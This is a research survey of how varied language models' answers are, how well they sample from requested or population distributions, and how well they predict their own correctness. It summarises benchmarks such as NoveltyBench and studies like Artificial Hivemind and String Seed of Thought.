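The model is about as varied as one that chose evenly among 2.2 cities.

A plain count also depends on the number of tries. Ten replies from this model would contain 2.6 different cities on average, and 100 replies would contain almost all five, so counts from experiments with different numbers of tries are not comparable. The effective number depends less on the number of tries, although a small sample still tends to underestimate it.

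An effective number near two can come from two equally common answers or from one dominant answer and many rare ones, so it helps to report the share of the most common answer as well. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reported both for metaphors about time, collecting 50 replies from each of 15 recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They used a language model to record what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies, and the effective number of comparisons was 6.23. However, 132 replies offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number was 1.86. Which effective number is right depends on whether a reply with several metaphors counts as one answer or several.

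### Validity and yield

All of these measures reward nonsense. If a model answered the city request with 100 random strings of letters, its effective number of answers would be 100. Variety therefore has to be read together with validity, the share of replies that meet the request. Sorensen and colleagues combine the two in a quantity called yield, the number of distinct valid answers in a fixed number of tries:

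yield = tries × validity × (distinct valid answers / valid answers)

Suppose one model gives 95 valid replies in 100 tries, but only 5 different ones, and another gives 40 valid replies, 30 of them different. Their yields, the numbers of different valid replies, are 5 and 30. The second model is better for generating test data if a program can easily discard the 60 failures, but much worse for someone who asks once and needs a usable reply.

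The instruction-tuned models that Sorensen and colleagues tested were closer to the first model. More than 70% of their replies were valid, but when the prompt contained no examples, the Qwen and Gemma models averaged only five or six distinct valid answers in 100 tries, and the Llama model averaged 24.

Yield doesn't depend on how often each answer occurs. The model that names one city 80 times and a model that names each of the five cities 20 times both have a yield of five. Reporting the effective number of valid answers alongside the yield would distinguish them.

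### NoveltyBench

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) designed *NoveltyBench*, the best-known test of variety, because most benchmarks score only one reply per prompt. They reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% scored replies this way. Of NoveltyBench's 1,100 prompts, the researchers wrote 100, which ask for random choices, facts with many correct answers, creative writing or opinions. The other 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT.

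The procedure first draws ten independent replies to each prompt at a temperature of 1, and a classifier then groups them. Two replies count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names is not a new answer. The classifier compares each new reply with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. The reply joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The number of groups is the first score, called distinct.

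The second score, utility, also takes quality into account. A separate model rates each reply from 1 to 10, and a reply earns its rating only if it starts a new group. The formula assumes that after each reply the user asks for another with probability p, which the researchers set to 0.8. For k replies with ratings uᵢ, the score is

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

where newᵢ is 1 if reply i starts a new group and 0 otherwise. Ten different, perfect replies score 10. If a model gives one perfect reply ten times, only the first counts and the score is 2.24.

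The 20 models that Zhang and colleagues tested are now old, but their scores show why both measures are needed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers and a utility of 2.36, barely above the score for repeating one perfect reply. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave the most distinct answers (6.74), but its utility was only 2.81 because many of its replies were poor. Gemma 2 2B gave fewer distinct answers (5.66) but had the highest utility (4.63). Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family, though Llama 3.1 405B gave more distinct answers than the 70B model. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also reports that the loss of variety from supervised fine-tuning gets worse with scale.

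To compare the models with people, Zhang and colleagues had eight members of their team answer the 100 prompts they had written. The eight people's answers were more varied than eight replies from most of the models. Asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, they named seven different mathematicians, while GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani in four of five published replies. They also recommended eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time. Zhang and colleagues consider their own variety a rough lower bound for people in general, because they all work or study at one institution. But they also knew what the benchmark was for, which may have encouraged unusual answers.

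The researchers also tried to make three models more varied. Paraphrasing the prompt or instructing the model to give unique answers helped only slightly. When they kept the earlier replies in the conversation and asked for a different one, all three models roughly matched the variety of the human writers. The models could therefore produce the missing answers, but rarely did when each request was independent.

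The weakest part of NoveltyBench is its classifier, which agreed with human judgments on only 79% of test pairs according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. Khoriaty and colleagues object that agreement with its labels may show only that two models agree. If the classifier wrongly separated one in five equivalent pairs, independently each time, it would count ten equivalent replies as about two distinct answers. Differences among models that score near two therefore mean little, but the gap between two and six is too large for such errors to explain.

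Few current models have a published NoveltyBench score. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) collects results from many creativity tests, and its table has a NoveltyBench score for Claude 3 Opus but none for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

### Sameness across different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users could get more variety by switching models. The study selected 100 open-ended requests from about 26,000 found in real conversations, and collected 50 replies to each request from each of more than 70 models. In 79% of cases, a single model's replies to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Replies from two different models were almost as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, used some of the same phrases to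 describe a line of iPhone cases.

For each request, Jiang and colleagues also pooled 1,250 replies from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar to one another. These came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 replies drawn at random would come from about 22 models. Nobody has measured how many people the 50 most similar replies would come from if 25 people had written the replies.

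The 0.8 figure is also hard to interpret, because nearly all the pairs it is compared with answer different requests. Those pairs, drawn at random from the whole collection, have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible replies to the same request share a subject, a language and usually a format, which raises their similarity even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the random pairs only show the scale and are not a matched baseline.

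Schaeffer and colleagues built a better baseline from the original replies by pairing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas using clusters of embeddings for one estimate and a language model's labels for another. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.72 with clusters and 0.70 with labels, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of the original experiments, which used a sampling method intended to increase variety, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much of the original contrast came from comparing replies on different subjects.

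Their baseline may be too high, because it also consists of model replies, which could share a style that makes different ideas look more similar. Only a human baseline would settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues began crowdsourcing one but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People may also favour the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time, in which case the models' preference for it would partly reflect human writing.

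Tests of newer models still find the repetition reported in the original study. For the 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, the average similarity among one model's metaphors on one subject was 0.805. Time was among the least varied of their 12 subjects, so the river example overstates how repetitive the models are on other subjects. GPT-5.5's preference for Valparaíso is further evidence of repetition.

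### Repetition that the usual measures miss

An increase in measured variety need not mean more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their metaphor prompt in five ways, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With this wording, the effective rank of the pooled replies (roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary) rose from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the replies that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. Those rewordings also roughly doubled the share of replies it could not classify, so the count of ideas is uncertain too.

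Stories can repeat patterns that neither words nor embeddings capture well. Ten stories might have different characters, settings and vocabulary, yet all open with the weather and move from loss to reconciliation. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, examines two such patterns, a story's emotional arc and its type of opening. Both lost variety even when the model had gone through post-training designed to preserve it. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes one example of such training, in which the model learns more from good samples that differ from the others for the same prompt. If training measures difference by wording or embeddings, a model can meet the goal by changing the wording and keeping the same arc. The workshop paper tentatively attributes the loss of variety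 to training that exploits and amplifies preferences implicit in its reward.

Variety can also be lost within a single story or between kinds of fiction, and counting distinct replies to one prompt would detect neither loss. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave versions of OLMo 32B the beginnings of human-written stories and compared the continuations with the originals. They embedded each sentence, measured the jumps in topic from one sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of the jumps by their mean. A low value means that the topic shifts by similar amounts throughout the story, instead of staying the same for a while and then changing abruptly. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the average was 0.105 for the human text, 0.096 for the base model and 0.089 after supervised fine-tuning. Post-training also made continuations of magazine and amateur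 fiction more alike. The difference in style between these sources was more than 90% smaller in the final model's continuations than in the human ones.

Khoriaty and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require anyone to specify the patterns in advance. They show a base model several replies to the same prompt, one after another, and record how well it predicts each new one. If the replies share a plot, a phrase or a format, the later ones become easier to predict. The surprise of reply rₖ, in bits per byte of text, is

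aₖ = −log₂ P(rₖ | prompt, r₁ … rₖ₋₁) / bytes in rₖ

They average this over many random orderings and take the value for the last reply, aₙ. This alone would reward random characters, which remain surprising however many examples come first. They therefore multiply it by a coherence term:

score = C × aₙ, where C = 2^(−h)

Here h is the average surprise per byte when the base model processes each reply on its own. If h is 8 bits per byte for random text, C is 1/256 and the score is only 0.03. If a model repeats one fluent reply, C is high but aₙ is close to zero, so the score is also low.

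The researchers then applied the measure to the successive training stages of OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They sampled ten replies per prompt and cut them to equal length. The table gives the average scores.

| Stage of OLMo 2 7B | 150 general instructions | 39 NoveltyBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After preference training | 0.286 | 0.312 |
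| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about three-quarters of the total fall on the general instructions and somewhat less than two-thirds on the NoveltyBench prompts. But the base model received the bare prompt and the later versions received it in a chat format, so the first step combines the effects of training and format. Some of the lost variety may also have come from invalid answers, because a base model's continuation can ignore the request and still have a high C if it is fluent. Khoriaty and colleagues also skewed the sample of prompts by dropping those whose replies had a common length under 50 bytes, which probably removed many requests for a single name or number.

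The measure has not outperformed simpler ones. On the sets of human texts described earlier, it was less accurate than the embedding measure at every task, even though the researchers chose its formula after seeing the results. In an artificial test with one base model, it gave scrambled replies on several themes a higher score (0.29) than coherent ones (0.19). However, it can detect patterns across a whole set of replies, whereas average similarity compares only two at a time.

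Whether variety falls in both wording and meaning can also depend on the model. Word-based measures, embedding measures and conditional surprise all showed a drop in variety on OLMo 2. On Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found a loss of variety in meaning but not in wording.

### When is variety wanted?

A low score on any of these measures is a failure only if the request called for variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts requests by their purpose. When the aim is factual accuracy, different answers to the same question mean that some are wrong. Safety rules also require a model to behave consistently however a user phrases a request. But in creative writing and brainstorming, repetition is a failure. Variety is also desirable in depictions of people, because a model that always depicts the majority group leaves everyone else out.

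One request can call for both consistency and variety. Dhingra's example is a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions and safe doses should not change between replies, but the person should hear about a range of treatments. If a single reply lists the whole range, repeating it does no harm, but measures that compare whole replies would still record no variety. Some factual questions also have more than one answer. "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" has two, because the office changed hands on 20 January.

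For recommendations, the right amount of variety depends on whether the model should resemble one person or a group. Zhang and colleagues note that one person asked repeatedly for the best car would probably give the same answer each time, while a group of people would name many cars. Comparing one model with eight writers assumes that the model should resemble the group. This is reasonable for a system that advises millions of people, since it could otherwise recommend the same car to all of them, but less reasonable for one user who asks twice and expects consistent advice.

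NoveltyBench has the same maximum of ten distinct answers for every prompt, but ten is not always the ideal. For example, one prompt asks for the roll of a 20-sided die. Ten rolls of a fair die produce about eight different numbers on average, so a model that always gave ten different numbers would be more varied than the die.

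## Can a model produce answers in the proportions it is asked for?

When a request calls for answers in certain proportions, a model can give many different answers and still get the proportions wrong. The request may state these proportions, or they may come from an unstated convention or from facts about a group of people. Their source determines what an experimenter can test.

### Three kinds of request

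In an explicit request, the experimenter states the distribution, as in "draw one number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1" or "flip a coin that lands heads 70% of the time". The experimenter can then calculate the right proportions and count any departure from them as an error.

An implicit request, such as "name a random city", calls for randomness without giving probabilities. It can validly be read as making every city equally likely or as making large cities come up more often. Experimenters can therefore identify only gross failures, such as naming the same city nearly every time, and usually measure variety instead.

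In a population request, the user asks for answers in the proportions found in a group of people, such as voters' opinions, shoppers' purchases or travellers' destinations. Finding the correct proportions requires data on that group. A model can miss them because it lacks this information, even if it could reproduce any distribution stated in the prompt.

### Distances between distributions

Let P be the target distribution and Q the distribution of the model's answers. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

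TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

The total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change to match the requested proportions, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If a model is asked for 70% heads and 30% tails but always answers heads, the distance is ½ × (|0.7 − 1| + |0.3 − 0|) = 0.30.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, Mᵢ = (Pᵢ + Qᵢ)/2:

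JS(P, Q) = ½ × Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ × Σᵢ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

The coin that always lands heads scores 0.117. The maximum is ln 2, about 0.69, or 1 in papers that use base-2 logarithms.

Neither measure takes account of how far apart two numbers are. If a model answers every request for a die roll with 3, or every request with 6, the total variation distance is 0.83 in both cases. The Wasserstein-1 distance separates them:

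W₁ = ∫ |F̂(x) − F(x)| dx

Here F̂(x) is the share of the model's answers that are at most x, and F(x) is the share in the target. The result is the average distance the answers would have to move to match the target, which is 1.5 for the model that always rolls 3 and 2.5 for the one that always rolls 6. A single extreme answer can dominate this average. Baldelli and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, for draws from a distribution that almost never exceeds 5, and one reply of around 10³¹ pushed the distance above 10²⁸.

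With a limited number of draws, even a perfect sampler scores slightly above zero on all three.

### One call or a thousand

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to sample from 15 distributions, from a 70/30 coin to several rarely used outside statistics. They collected 1,000 draws from a single prompt (batch generation) and another 1,000 from separate calls that each asked for one draw (independent requests). They then checked each set of draws with a statistical test that a perfect sampler would fail about 1% of the time.

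A batch is the easier test because the model can correct for its earlier draws, as it can within a single conversation. A model could pass without any randomness by writing the same well-proportioned list every time.

With independent requests, ten of the 11 models failed on all 15 distributions, and the other passed only on the coin. In batches, the median model passed on one distribution and the best on six. The failures with independent requests were large. On the coin, five models had a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.32, about the same as a coin that always lands heads. For a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, three models did worse than a program that always answers 0.5, which would have a distance of 0.25.

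The distances are more informative than the pass rates, because passing depends on the number of draws. With 1,000 flips of the coin, the test accepts about 66% to 74% heads, and with 100 flips it would accept 58% to 82%. Zhao and colleagues describe models as getting worse as the number of draws increases. That may be true of long batches, where errors can accumulate. But independent calls can't influence one another, so a larger sample should mainly make an existing bias easier to detect.

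A batch can also have the right proportions but a predictable order. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a long list of random digits and got a pattern that repeated every ten values. Across repeated batches, the first value again missed the target proportions, which would happen if the later values were compensating for it. *Failure to Mix* (2025) suggests that requesting many answers, shuffling them and keeping one may not help either.

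The same bias appears when the random choice is a small part of a larger task. Zhao and colleagues had six models write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, in independent calls, and told them to place the correct answer evenly among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C in 54.6% of the questions and at A in 4.5%, so a student who knew no medicine could pass many exams by always choosing C. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8%. Baldelli and colleagues repeated the test on 12 other models and found total variation distances between 0.07 and 0.37 before any retraining.

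In another task, the models wrote descriptions of a person in a coat for an image generator, and the prompt gave target proportions for sex, ethnicity, height and coat colour. Llama 4 Scout described women 97% of the time, although the target was 50.5%. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green, when seven colours should have been equally common. The target standard deviation for height was 10 cm, but no model produced one above 5.6 cm.

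Sharpening of the requested distribution can't explain the ethnicity results. The prompt specified 57.5% White, 20% Hispanic, 12.6% Black, 6.5% Asian and 3.4% other. DeepSeek-V3.2 described Asian people 28.5% of the time and Hispanic people 6%, while GPT-4o described Asian people 33.5% of the time and never described Hispanic people. Sharpening, which raises the probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescales them, would have kept Hispanic people in second place and made White people more common. Instead, both models moved Asian people into second place and described fewer White people than the target. Sharpening may still have played a part, but only by acting on a different distribution from the one in the prompt.

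### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

Gu and colleagues use a security task to show why it matters that models can describe the requested proportions correctly and still fail to produce them. The model guards four servers and can inspect one per request, while an attacker who has watched its past choices attacks the server the model inspects least. The prompt tells the model to choose each server with equal probability, which would limit the attacker to a 75% success rate. In 1,024 independent calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server D only 0.1% of the time, so an attack on D would succeed 99.9% of the time.

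Some of the biases seem to come from training data, such as a preference for 7 and 42. Others depend on an option's position in the prompt. When the researchers listed five moves as left, right, up, down and fire, the models tended to pick "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front, the models favoured "left" and "right". The third item was a favourite both times, as C often is among four exam answers. Changing the temperature, even to settings as high as 10, did not make the samples pass the tests, and many replies no longer followed the required format.

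Gu and colleagues then put a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt and asked the model to use it. Given 0.639 and seven colours, Qwen3-32B divided the interval into seven equal parts, found that 0.639 fell in the fifth, and answered with the fifth colour, purple. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it used the standard formula

x = μ + σ × Φ⁻¹(u)

where u is the supplied number and Φ⁻¹(u) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability u. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for evenly distributed digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for the normal distribution. On the digits, the four larger models all had the same test result to two decimal places, which suggests that they converted nearly every number correctly and that the remaining unevenness came from the supplied numbers.

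Stating a distribution and sampling from it are therefore separate abilities. To simulate a 70/30 coin flip in a one-word answer, the model has to assign "heads" a probability of 70%. Being able to write "70%" does not ensure that it will, so its stated and token probabilities can differ for a coin flip, just as they can for a trivia answer. If the model reasons first, some step in the reasoning still has to make the choice with the right probabilities. If the prompt supplies a random number, the task becomes arithmetic with one correct answer, which capable models do well.

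Gu and colleagues turned off reasoning so they could directly read the probability of each digit when the prompt asked for a random one. Olmo 3 7B Think, a model trained to reason at length, gave 3 a probability of 69% and 7 a probability of 15%. Its base model gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%. From the base model to the Think model, the effective number of digits fell from 9.6 to 2.7, and the total variation distance from a uniform distribution rose from 0.11 to 0.65.

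Post-training evidently made this failure much worse, but the comparison makes the base model look too good. An even spread is correct here, but a model that ignored the instruction and had no idea which digit came next would also be expected to produce one. Asking for uneven proportions would distinguish between the two explanations. Post-training also did more than sharpen the base model's distribution. The base model rated 4 slightly more likely than 3, but after post-training 3 was about 16 times as likely as 4. Sharpening can't reverse that order, because it raises all the probabilities to the same power, greater than 1, and rescales them.

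Letting a model run code is the obvious remedy for explicit requests, but it can fail. Gemini models wrote programs that called a random number function without setting a seed, the starting value that determines its output. The environment apparently used the same seed each time, so independent calls returned the same value. Telling the models to take the seed from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction. Calls made at nearly the same moment could still produce biased results.

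### String Seed of Thought

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, try to get the randomness from the model itself by prompting it to write a random string and then manipulate the string to choose an answer. Models usually use one of two methods. The simpler one adds up the characters' numerical codes and takes the remainder after division. For example, suppose a coin should land heads 70% of the time, and remainders 0 to 6 mean heads. The codes of "kQ7z" are 107, 81, 55 and 122, which sum to 365 and leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 10, so this flip is heads. The other method multiplies each code by a different power of a fixed number before adding, so the order of the characters also matters.

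This can work even though models are bad at choosing random characters, because the biases partly cancel. Suppose each character's code is odd 80% of the time, independently of the others. If one character decided a coin flip meant to be fair, the split would be 80/20. If the flip instead depends on whether the sum of ten characters' codes is odd or even, the error shrinks to ½ × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.003, and the split is 50.3/49.7. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this for independent characters, and a related result for dependent ones that requires a more elaborate calculation. The proofs also help explain an apparent conflict with Gu and colleagues, who found that models asked to make up their own numerical seed kept choosing the same ones. The result is then as biased as the choice of seed, whereas a long string can vary enough to reduce the bias.

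The string prompt produced large gains on explicit requests. Misaki and Akiba asked models for 100 flips of a 30/70 coin, each in an independent call, and repeated the experiment ten times. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o's Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.117 in every run, the score for giving the likelier side every time. The string prompt reduced it to 0.010. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the divergence fell from 0.070 to 0.0015, about the same as the 0.0019 that a true random number generator scored over 100 flips.

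The string prompt's advantage was smaller for open-ended requests. On NoveltyBench's 100 handwritten prompts, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 4.70 distinct answers in eight tries with an ordinary request for variety and 6.19 with the string prompt. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 gave 5.57 distinct answers, with a slightly higher utility score than the string prompt (6.03 against 5.92). The model often wrote a list of candidates and used the string to pick one, and it then could not give an answer that wasn't on the list.

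The method needs a model that can do the arithmetic, and Misaki and Akiba report that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may fail. A larger model can take a shortcut, such as using only the first character, and any bias in that character then carries over to the answer. Every draw requires a passage of reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues found the prompt brittle and weaker than fine-tuning on mathematical distributions across the models they tested. The method also leaves the model unchanged, as an external random number generator does, so it can't be used to test for a common cause.

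### Answering for a population

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of survey respondents. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models where a traveller of a given age and education would fly from a given US airport. Each model wrote out probabilities for 300 possible destinations, usually 20 times.

Each model named much the same leading destinations when it answered again, but different models disagreed widely, even within one family. Across 20 traveller profiles, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between three sizes of Llama averaged 0.36 to 0.50, out of a maximum of 0.69, and the two largest had the same top destination for only 30% of the profiles. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. However, changing the traveller's age moved the distribution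 by 0.33, and their data don't show that this is smaller than the 0.36 difference between the two largest models. They did not compare the answers with real trips, so they can't say which model was closest. But distributions that far apart can't all be accurate, and consistent answers from a model aren't evidence that the answers are right.

A pilot experiment in the same study compared the answers a model sampled with the distributions it wrote out. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B for a single destination from Indianapolis 300 times. At a temperature of 0.2, it named Chicago O'Hare every time. At a temperature of 1, it named O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway the rest of the time. When it wrote out probabilities instead, it included about 35 airports. At a temperature of 1, the effective number of destinations was 1.1 for the single answers and about 19 for the written distributions.

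This evidence is weaker than that from the coin flips, because naming the most likely destination is a reasonable answer to a question about one traveller. But a simulation of 300 travellers that used a separate call for each would send nearly all of them to Chicago. A researcher could avoid this by having the model write the distribution once and sampling from it with a program, although any errors in the written distribution would remain.

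In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared models with people using their own collection of human data, Psych-201. It contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each record is a transcript of one person's session, including the instructions and every choice. The researchers averaged −ln of the probability that a model gave to each human response. As in pre-training, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the human proportions.

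Researchers compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions. The base model did better in almost every pair. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, small by the usual conventions but consistent. Among instruction-tuned Qwen models, the effect grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. A base model may have an advantage on a transcript because it was trained only to continue text, though the result held when the researchers changed the prompt format.

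Binz and colleagues also tested whether the post-trained models were only too deterministic. Suppose 70% of people press one key and 30% another. A model that predicts 70/30 has a loss of 0.61, and one that has sharpened this to 93/7 has a loss of 0.85. Both rate the same key as more likely, so their top predictions are right equally often. Sharpening alone would therefore raise the loss and leave accuracy unchanged. Accuracy fell as well, so post-training also changed which responses the models rated most likely. The test does not show how much of the increase in loss came from each change.

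Telling a model details about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, did not help: it changed the fit by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier and smaller version of the collection, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training set. Further training can therefore bring a model closer to human proportions when the training objective is to predict what people do.

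## Can a model tell in advance which tasks it will get right?

In self-assessment, a model predicts before starting a task whether it will get it right. It can base this prediction only on the task and whatever it can detect about its own abilities. Once it has finished an answer, it can also look for mistakes in it before stating its confidence, so well-calibrated confidence in finished answers doesn't guarantee accurate self-assessment.

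A self-assessment can also be accurate without any self-knowledge. Suppose a test has 50 questions that every model gets right and 50 that no model gets right. A model that can tell easy questions from hard ones will predict its own results with an AUROC of 1, but the same predictions will be just as accurate for every other model. To test for self-knowledge, experimenters have to look at questions that some models get right and others get wrong.

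### A trained predictor of success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, distinguished between two probabilities. P(True), the true-or-false variant of answer likelihood, applies to a specific answer the model has already seen. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly, given only the question.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" estimates P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, by adding a small component to a base model. The component reads the model's internal state at the end of the question and outputs a probability. To create the training data, the model answered each trivia question 30 times at a temperature of 1. If 20 answers were right, the data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so predicting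 two-thirds gave the lowest loss.

The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, predicted whether it would answer new trivia questions correctly with an AUROC of 0.864, and its predictions were well calibrated. Without further training, the AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on supplying the missing last word of a passage. Its probabilities on these three tasks were often badly calibrated, mostly because they were too low. Training on all four tasks raised the AUROC on the missing words to 0.853.

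P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. On the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall came before the question.

To check whether the predictor had learned only how hard questions are in general, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two models of the same size but with different pre-training data, then looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. One model's average predicted chance of being correct was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only the other did. For the other model, the averages were 48% and 41%. The predictions were therefore partly specific to each model, but gaps of 5 and 7 points are small given that exactly one model got each question right.

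### Self-knowledge and shared difficulty

Psychologists have a measure that separates self-monitoring from ability, which the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) applies to language models. The quantity d′ measures how well someone's answers distinguish between the alternatives, and meta-d′ measures how well their confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. Their ratio is

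M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as expected given the person's ability, so the ratio can be used to compare a strong model with a weak one. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) used a related measure and found that models that scored higher on it gained more accuracy when they answered only the half of the questions on which they were most confident (rank correlation 0.80). However, a model can also have a high M-ratio if its confidence closely follows how difficult questions are in general, so the ratio doesn't show whether the information is about the model itself.

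A more direct test is to have another model make the predictions. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer an exam question correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, but a predictor that always answered "yes" would have done about as well, because Llama got 78.3% of the questions right. Having a record of past results helped a predictor more than being the same model as the one it was predicting. When predictors could see the answers, one trained on the results of eight models had an AUROC of 0.890 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.857 for one trained only on Llama's own results.

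Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge because models mostly get the same questions right and wrong. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Each probe used internal states recorded after either that model or another one had read the question. On the full question sets, the other model's states usually worked about as well. When they kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes using the model's own states did about 5% better on factual questions and no better in mathematics.

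Selecting these questions may exaggerate the factual advantage. A probe that reads another model's states learns that when those states indicate success, the target model usually succeeds too. On the selected questions, one model always succeeds where the other fails, so the probe's most useful signal becomes misleading. An advantage would still imply that the target model's own states contain some private information, but it would overstate how much.

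A model's statements do not necessarily reflect all the information in its internal states. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) also used probes on states recorded before the first token of an answer. Across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, these probes predicted success better than the confidence the models stated in advance did.

### Twenty models predict their own results

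Moran and Whiting tested models' stated self-assessments on a larger scale. They looked for what they call individuated metacognition, a model's ability to judge its own chances on a particular question, without attempting it, in a way that adds information beyond other models' judgments. Their 20 models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The six benchmarks, with 421 to 1,000 questions each, covered general knowledge, academic subjects, law, two levels of mathematics and scientific programming. Each model answered yes or no to whether it could solve a problem, and the researchers separately recorded whether it did.

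Some models answer yes much more often than others, which makes ordinary correlations between their answers misleading. Suppose two models rank 100 questions identically by difficulty, but one answers yes to the easiest 80 and the other to the easiest 40. Their answers differ on 40 questions even though their rankings are the same. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model has a hidden, normally distributed confidence signal and answers yes when the signal exceeds a threshold. This method estimates the correlation between the hidden signals, which is 1 in this example.

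They then calculated how much of the variation a single shared factor could explain. On general knowledge, one factor explained about 55% of the variation in confidence, and another explained about 68% of the variation in performance. The two factors correlated at 0.59 across all questions, but at only 0.23 after the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed. The models thus tended to be more confident on the same questions, but this shared confidence did not predict performance very accurately on the remaining questions. The hidden-signal assumption failed on mathematics and programming, so the factor results there are only exploratory.

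To look for self-knowledge, Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs. For each question, they subtracted one model's confidence from the other's, did the same with their results, and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, between the two sets of differences. A positive τ means the more confident model tends to be the one that succeeds. The average τ was 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on the harder mathematics benchmark and 0.072 on the easier one.

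A small positive τ can arise even if neither model can tell which particular questions it will get right. A model that always predicts failure and always fails will have a positive τ when paired with a competent model. Among pairs of models with similar accuracy, the relation vanished on every benchmark except the easier mathematics one. There it came mainly from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length. Models with this training often solved the problem when asked only whether they could, so their "predictions" reflected the result of an attempt.

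Pairs of reasoning models had no significant τ, which Moran and Whiting expected if both models were computing answers. This part of their explanation is less convincing, because two models that have each tried a problem should differ in confidence when their attempts turn out differently. The lack of a significant τ may only mean that these models rarely disagreed.

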